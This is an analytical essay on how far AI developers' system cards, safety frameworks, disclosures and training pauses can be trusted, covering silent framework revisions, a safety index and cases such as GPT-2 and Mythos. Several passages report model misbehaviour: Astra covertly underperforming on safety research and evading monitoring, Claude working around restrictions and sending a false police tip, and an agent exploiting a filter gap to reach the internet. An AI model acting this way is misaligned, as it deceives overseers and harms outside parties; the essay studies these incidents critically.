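A late report also permanently loses part of its value. One purpose of a system card is to show that a company looked at the risks before it decided to release the model. If a card is dated three weeks after the launch, even if it describes excellent tests, readers have only the company's word that staff finished them before that decision.

### Disclosures that hurt the discloser

Some companies also publish findings that make them look bad. On 4 November 2026, two months after it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16% of the graded items on the capability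 tasks but only about 10% on the safety tasks, and it did not disclose that it had done worse.

OpenAI was fairly direct about the finding. It reported that its monitoring had mostly missed the behaviour, that the gap had grown during training, and that its researchers could not identify the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The model's lower effort coincided with ethical doubts, and OpenAI acknowledged that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

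*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. Mostly, the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

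The unflattering facts themselves are easy to believe, because a company gains little by inventing a fault in its own product. The reports also suggest that someone at the company was looking for faults. OpenAI had to design and run matched tasks before it could report the gap, which a careless company would probably never have found. This fits Spence's condition, since the signal took less effort for a company that already had researchers on the problem.

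A less generous reading is that a company admits failures to build a reputation for honesty, which is valuable and which the Future of Life Institute's index already rewards. Admitting to a false tip that the police had marked as spam can be worthwhile if it makes people believe the company's next claim, about something they can't check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

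METR's access gives a rare glimpse of what such a report leaves out. In the public version of the same August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

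Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out most of the doubt, and the omission favoured the company. A developer can volunteer embarrassing facts and still present an important number too favourably, so readers should believe such disclosures without assuming they are complete.

The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. If Anthropic wants to be known for candour, it has more to lose than a secretive company if it is caught hiding something. That risk discourages concealment only if someone is in a position to detect it. In this case METR was, because Anthropic had given it access.

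### Does criticism teach companies to keep quiet?

Candid companies often get worse headlines than quiet ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) said in its full headline that Astra "admits it is better at hiding". Fortune reported that Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting a false tip "unacceptable". The complaint was fair, but a company that never looked for such incidents would not have faced it.

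Suppose that publishing a fault costs a company $5 million in lost sales, and that hiding it costs $20 million if it leaks and nothing if it doesn't. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of a leak is below 25%. If harsh criticism raises the cost of publishing to $10 million, hiding is cheaper up to a 50% chance. These figures are invented, but companies must make some such estimate, and most faults in an AI model probably have a low chance of leaking.

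One case counts against this worry. In the 319-page card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give less effective help to people trying to build competing frontier models, and that those users would not be able to see this. Readers found the passage, and Willison describes a "huge outcry" over a policy "tucked away" in the card. Anthropic apologised, said it would make the safeguards visible, and revised the card within two days of publication.

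Without the disclosure, users might have blamed their own code for months. Outsiders read the system card, objected to a decision and got it changed, which is what supporters of system cards hope for. A cynical executive could conclude instead that the company would have avoided the affair by leaving out one paragraph.

Anthropic does not seem to have drawn that lesson, because it published its account of Claude's unintended actions four months later. But it is only one company, and it may value a reputation for safety more than most. The companies most easily deterred from publishing would leave no trace of what they withheld, so counting disclosures cannot show how large the effect is.

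Critics can condemn what a company did without also condemning it for the admission, and they can put the same question to its competitors. For instance, a reporter writing about Astra's poor work on safety research could ask Google, Meta and xAI whether they had run the same comparison on their own models, and print the answers next to OpenAI's figures.

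## Published safety promises and how they are revised

A safety framework sets out how a developer will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so, whereas a system card describes tests the company has already run. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

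Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a fairly typical framework. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to run full tests whenever a model became notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. That could mean a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods, or six months of accumulated refinements. If Anthropic could not show through these tests that the model was well short of the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stronger safeguards, called ASL-3.

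Anthropic kept this promise in May 2025, when it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for some models although it was not certain that those models had reached the threshold. But that same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees with regular access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It justified the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main route to the harms in question.

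Unlike a report on past events, a safety promise concerns future conduct, so the company that made it can change it before it falls due. In CSET's terms, a developer ties its own hands by publishing a framework, but it can remove that constraint by publishing a new version. How much outsiders can learn from the framework therefore depends partly on whether they would notice such a change.

### Counting the changes nobody announced

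Companies usually publish an account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from that account alone. The study covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, though only seven developers had issued more than one numbered version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting a commitment once for each pair it appeared in.

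Zhu counted any statement that the company would do something as a commitment, even if it said "may" rather than "must". He looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. He also recorded new commitments. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the duty was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Rewording that left the commitment equally strong did not count as material.

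Zhu then sorted the material changes by how well the company's account described them.

| What changed | What the company's account said | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced a rule against releasing "high" risk models with one allowing release once safeguards reduce the risk | The list of changes stated it | Announced |
| Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | The announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions | Partly announced |
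| OpenAI turned a commitment to enable outside research and government access into a discretionary clause | None of the 12 listed changes mentioned it | Silent |

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions for which the company had published an account. The company described 140 of them properly, mentioned only the general topic of 134 (partly announced), and omitted 118 (silent). The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30%. The strict rate also counts the partly announced changes and is 64%.

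The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's, which made 21 material changes but came with a list of only six items. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. Its latest revision removed a numerical limit on how often its model may be dishonest in a test and substituted a general statement about acceptable risk. Some changes came without a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same label, which no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones.

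Longer accounts were not much better. The strict rate fell more clearly with the number of separate items a company listed than with the number of words it wrote, though eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern. A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but the two summaries Anthropic published with it omitted or only partly announced two of them. However, an important change can be hard to spot in a redline among minor corrections to punctuation, and Anthropic did not say in anything it published whether two of the five changes made the commitment stronger or weaker.

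### Mostly looser, and less often announced

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, the share falls to just under half. New commitments are not always as valuable as existing ones, but a reader who sees only the 75% figure could easily think the frameworks are shrinking. Several have grown, and Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments.

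Companies were also less open about weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to mention the general topic of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear how the promise had changed. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months. Its list of changes reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers cannot tell from it whether the discussions will become more or less frequent.

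Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in these lists of changes. The staff who write them may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that also changed, but that wouldn't explain why the gaps favour the company. The pattern better fits sociologists' descriptions of organisations that display their rules to outsiders while quietly relaxing them. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may just be proud of what they have added.

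The exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Versions of Claude did the first pass and the repeat checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote the frameworks behind 165 of the 392 changes. The AI coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed much less on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, and on that question their agreement with Zhu's final codes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

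When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The results also depend on how the text is divided, since the strict rate dropped to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. Nobody has done a similar study of other safety documents, such as airlines' safety manuals, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at this. The study provides strong evidence that readers cannot rely on a company's summary, but weaker evidence for any particular rate.

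### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, was the largest revision in Zhu's sample, with 86 material changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic had described the policy as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. In version 3.0, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

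| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous model are not ready | Use interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Publish an assessment of the risk and explain any decision to go ahead |
| A model in training needs better security than Anthropic has | Pause training until the security is in place | No general duty to pause |
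| A competitor is less careful | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not meet its own industry recommendations |
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | No special rule | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as the lead lasts |
| State-backed hackers might steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research | Security against them is required | Security against them is an industry recommendation |

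Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must keep a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and report whether it meets them. If Anthropic decides that a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and that the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer must see the full report.

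Anthropic (2026) explained in a blog post why it was revising its safety policy. It said the old policy had led its staff to build better safeguards, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds had proved vague. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the protection that future models might need. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

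Anthropic wrote that defining its future safeguards loosely enough to guarantee compliance would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes a blunter explanation that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave TIME: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic's blog post discusses the problems openly but is much less clear about the result. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened with the news that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's post never uses the word "pause", so readers had to infer the change from a sentence about "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu generously counted that sentence as announcing the end of both the pause pledge and the duty to delete weights. Even so, 58 of the 86 changes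 were silent under the strict standard. Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 to record any differences from the previous version in a change log, but the entry for version 3.0 describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund discuss how much Anthropic gave up. They point out that the old footnote already made every commitment conditional in principle. If a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could have lowered its own, provided that it admitted the overall risk and pressed the American government to act. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it did not lower any safeguard already in use.

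The default did change, though. The old policy required Anthropic to keep its safeguards high unless it could point to a reckless competitor. The new one requires it to delay only if it has clear evidence that it has a lead, or strong evidence that all its main competitors are being careful. Such evidence will often be hard to get, and without it Anthropic may go ahead.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively, then more positively. They saw three options: Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and then use the footnote to escape it, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because a company that plans to use an escape clause has a reason to understate the extra risk it creates. They also worried that Anthropic still assesses itself in the new reports, and that other companies would loosen their commitments without the additional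 disclosure.

Their argument is persuasive as advice to Anthropic in February 2026, but less comforting to anyone who had trusted the company because of the pledge. According to the TIME article that Enterprise AI World quotes, Anthropic's leaders had for years held up the promise as evidence that they would resist commercial pressure. The clearest evidence would have come from keeping the pledge when doing so meant falling behind, and Anthropic acknowledged when it changed the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It did pay for the ASL-3 safeguards, at what it called "reasonable costs". A promise kept while costs are reasonable and rewritten before they become severe is worth something, but it is little evidence of how the company will behave when a great deal of money is at stake.

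Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, with a redline each time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The threshold for AI that automates AI research has changed. Anthropic repeats this threshold in a separate compliance document, and revised the wording there in June and July 2026. It gave reasons in a list of changes but has withdrawn the document's earlier versions, so readers can't compare the texts. By the autumn, METR and Anthropic were discussing how close the company's models had come to this threshold.

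### Grading the retreat

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. One of its reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The pledges did not last long. Anthropic's original pledge lasted, in some form, for 29 months. Sixteen months after its first framework, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Meta's rule against releasing high-risk models lasted 14 months. Meta can reasonably defend the change, because the new rule still requires it to show that safeguards reduce a model's risk to a moderate level before release. The third version of Google DeepMind's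 framework allows it to consider how much risk its model adds beyond what competitors have already released.

For the index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades.

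| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

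"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and might escape human control. The four companies without a published framework were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had promised in Seoul to publish one.

The panel that criticised Anthropic's retreat also gave its framework the best grade, a B-, because reviewers valued its detailed thresholds, its description of possible harms and its plans for outside review. A customer who saw only the grade could conclude that Anthropic's promises were secure, although one reviewer's main worry was that they were not.

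The institute also concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It said that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match how their companies did business and which laws they supported. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a plausible reading of the public record, though a company might oppose a particular safety bill because it thinks the bill is badly written. The institute concedes that it can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are true, so it would miss a company whose private conduct contradicts its public statements.

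The index reflects the judgement of a panel chosen by a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. On the institute's website, one reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accuses companies of planning to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

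One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the index's previous edition, lists that statement among the institute's own projects. A company can thus lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's campaign. In comments to Axios, Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

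These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses. Whether the loosening deserves a C or a B is a matter of opinion, but anyone can compare the old and new frameworks, and Zhu's quotations from them support the institute's account that all four companies loosened their frameworks.

By mid-2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all speaking in favour of being able to slow down or pause. The institute found that each statement depended on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could check. None offered to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause.

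### Were earlier promises kept?

A company can also break a promise without revising it. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as external testing, protecting unreleased models from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. In the 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments and applied it to what all sixteen companies had made public.

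OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen got zero. A company that got zero may still have had excellent security and kept quiet about it, as security experts often advise. The study shows that two years after the companies made the promise, outsiders could not tell whether most of them had kept it. Some of that secrecy was avoidable, because a company can name the standard it follows or publish an auditor's conclusion without telling thieves anything useful.

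A safety promise should be easier to check if it includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. Computing power was the resource its researchers most wanted, so the pledge looked like a costly signal.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune cited unnamed people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman replied to Leike that the company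 had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research.

OpenAI gave no public figure for what the team had used, so Fortune's account rests on its sources. Any figure would have been hard to judge, because the pledge did not specify whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 10,000 chips then, the pledge amounted to 2,000. Many readers would still have remembered "20%" once the company had 100,000 chips, when it could have honoured the pledge with 2% of them.

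OpenAI presumably kept records of who used its computers, so an accountant with access to those records could have determined in a few days whether the company had fulfilled its pledge. The pledge specified an amount and a period, but it gave nobody outside the company the right to inspect the records.

### The case for changing a promise

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. When Anthropic wrote its first one in 2023, language models mostly held conversations. Models can now use computers and carry out long tasks alone, and some of the original rules no longer work well. Anthropic had required a full assessment every three months, but found that its staff were rushing through frequent tests when they could have been designing better ones, so it lengthened the period to six months. Zhu's method would probably record that change as a weakening, though it may have made the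 testing more useful. Revisions have also filled gaps in Google DeepMind's framework, which now covers manipulation, misaligned models and risks from models that only its own staff use.

The argument about competitors is harder to assess. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

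Suppose a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a disaster, and a careless rival's add 3. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from 4 points to 3. The pause increases the total only if it raises the rival's risk by more than 1 point. That could happen if the rival had been copying the careful company's safeguards, or if competition had been forcing the rival to look responsible. So a company that argues that pausing would increase risk is claiming that its presence reduces the risk from others by more than its own models add. These numbers are invented, and no company has published real ones.

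Other developers have copied Anthropic's framework and its filters against biological weapons, but Williams and Freund fear that some will also follow Anthropic when it loosens its rules. They think a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to solve the problem that Anthropic says it cannot solve alone.

Every developer can make the same argument about its competitors. The institute's reviewers complained that all the leading frameworks now allow looser rules when competitors are lax, which could lead each company to relax because it expects the others to. Conditional promises could also let two companies pause without either falling behind, if each promises to pause when the other does and can check that the other has. Anthropic's appendix on competitors has roughly this purpose, but so far the companies have no dependable way to check on each other.

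Developers could make their safety promises more informative and still revise them as they learn. Zhu proposes that they list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which goes further than the accounts that Californian and European rules now require. Advance notice would also help. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a new policy before any change took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish on the same day. A company that gave six months' notice before loosening a safeguard could still correct its mistakes, but it could not drop a promise as soon as keeping it became burdensome.

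## Warnings, withheld models and pauses

A company can withhold a finished model or stop work on the next one instead of making promises. When it says a model is too dangerous to release, it implies that it is careful and that it has built something very powerful. Investors and customers may care more about the model's power than the company's caution, which is why critics often treat such warnings as advertising.

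Withholding a model costs a company sales, but it costs the least when the model is weak. Suppose a powerful model would earn $500 million in six months and a mediocre one $20 million, and that a reputation for having built something dangerous is worth $100 million in new investment. Only the company with the mediocre model would gain by withholding it for those six months. This reverses Spence's condition for an informative signal, which is that the signal must cost less for those with higher quality. The company's warning becomes informative only if someone outside the company can test the model and expose an exaggeration.

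### What each reading predicts

The two readings lead to different expectations about what happens after the warning.

| | If the danger is real and the company careful | If the warning is mainly advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | People who can check the claim or repair the damage, including competitors | Favoured customers and friendly journalists |
| What the company publishes | Enough for specialists to judge, with dangerous details held back for a time | Striking examples and few methods |
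| What revenue it loses | Sales it could have made | Little, because the model was unfinished or too expensive to run |
| Whether rivals confirm the danger | Others find the same ability and take similar precautions | Others release similar models without trouble |

Knowing that a company is careful, or that it wants publicity, does not settle whether its model is dangerous. Confirmation by rivals is probably the best of these tests, because competitors normally have reason to play down each other's achievements. Such confirmation is weaker evidence when the rival is about to announce an equally alarming model of its own.

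### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a research paper, sample texts and a version about one-twelfth the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI sold no products at the time, so withholding the model lost it no sales. Some journalists tried the full model before most researchers could, which is consistent with OpenAI having withheld it for publicity. But from May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with outside partners who studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text, and that fits a concern about safety.

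In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released a model about the same size as OpenAI's full GPT-2, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reasoned that others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to spot generated text. When OpenAI later released the full GPT-2, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Events therefore did little to support the warning. But the absence of misuse is hard to interpret, because the versions available until then may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI had also presented the staged release as an experiment in handling stronger models later. Within nine months it reversed its decision to withhold the full model, although it could have kept the model private for longer if it had been interested only in mystique.

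### Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Its staff had found that the model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and to some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations could repair the flaws, and some compete with Anthropic, so the choice is consistent with caution as the motive. They were also desirable customers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay several times the price of its best public model.

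Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws without helping attackers, because nobody had fixed them yet. For some, it published a hash of its description, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the original description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

It is much harder to tell what Anthropic gave up. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and the company may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted it.

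Outsiders confirmed much of the claim about the model's power. In AISI's test, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the task, but AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders. Mozilla reported that the model had helped it find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. However, the security company AISLE showed that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased when given the relevant piece of code. Searching a whole program is much harder, but AISLE's result suggests that Mythos's lead was smaller than the announcement implied.

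Sam Altman dismissed the launch as marketing based on fear. Five months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely unaided. OpenAI had an interest in making its own product sound impressive, but after Altman's remark it also had some reason to avoid agreeing with Anthropic.

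All of this evidence concerns the model's power. It does not show that Anthropic was careful, and some later events raise doubts about whether it was. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised people had used Mythos Preview, and in July its successor, Mythos 5, attacked a real software project during AISI's test. The attack made the danger more believable but also weakened confidence in the precautions, though AISI shared responsibility for the test's internet access.

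Anthropic later released its strongest model to the public as Fable, behind strong safeguards. The release doesn't show whether the company was being careful or had used the danger for publicity, because a careful company would release the model once its safeguards worked, and one seeking publicity would also release it eventually. How well the public version's safeguards resist attack would be better evidence.

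### The pauses of 2026

Stopping work on a future model is harder to interpret than withholding a finished one, because outsiders have nothing to test and cannot see what the company would otherwise have done. OpenAI and Anthropic announced four such delays in the second half of 2026.

| Announced | What the company held back | Duration | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for its newest model | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
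| Late September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent had reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | Unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the August pause as part of a temporary slowdown in scaling. OpenAI also announced new rules for monitoring its training runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they would have to pause the run immediately.

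An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how those rules worked. An agent in a training run was meant to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. The shutdown appears to have missed the August deadline, unless staff had thought for a while that the alert was false.

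OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the dates of the halt that followed as 20 September to 1 October. But the wider halt may have lasted only about six of those eleven days. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause the other work, according to its statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places that second decision hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September.

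This halt was more informative than a vague slowdown because OpenAI set conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then attack the system again to look for others. By the end it had added two independent layers of blocking, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough.

The halt may also have set OpenAI back less than it would have when demand was lower. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power can use idle training chips to serve customers, if the chips suit both jobs. OpenAI maintains that the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable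 AI* (ai-today.org, 2026), but outsiders can't easily check how much. Still, the incident was real, and OpenAI would have had good reason to stop even with chips to spare.

When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Admitting that a model exceeds its instructions advertises it less than calling it too powerful to release, so OpenAI's statement is easier to believe. However, the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a show of restraint was especially useful.

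### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

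In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked how anyone could tell the delay from safetywashing. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one model and planned to spend the next weeks refining it anyway. Outsiders had no earlier schedule to compare with the new one. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some protection, but an employee might have nothing definite to expose if the delay happened to suit the company's plans.

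A training schedule dated before the decision and records of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December would help settle the matter. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, who might be able to see both.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Amodei also proposed legislation in the same essay, and investors may have liked the idea of rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. But anyone who calls the delay a painful sacrifice has to explain why Anthropic's shareholders seemed to gain from the announcement.

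### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its own model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how long the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Every two or three weeks of delay in training would therefore postpone them by about one day.

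The effect is so small because only the pretraining run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods, using the models they already have, and can apply what they learn when the run begins. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's estimate.

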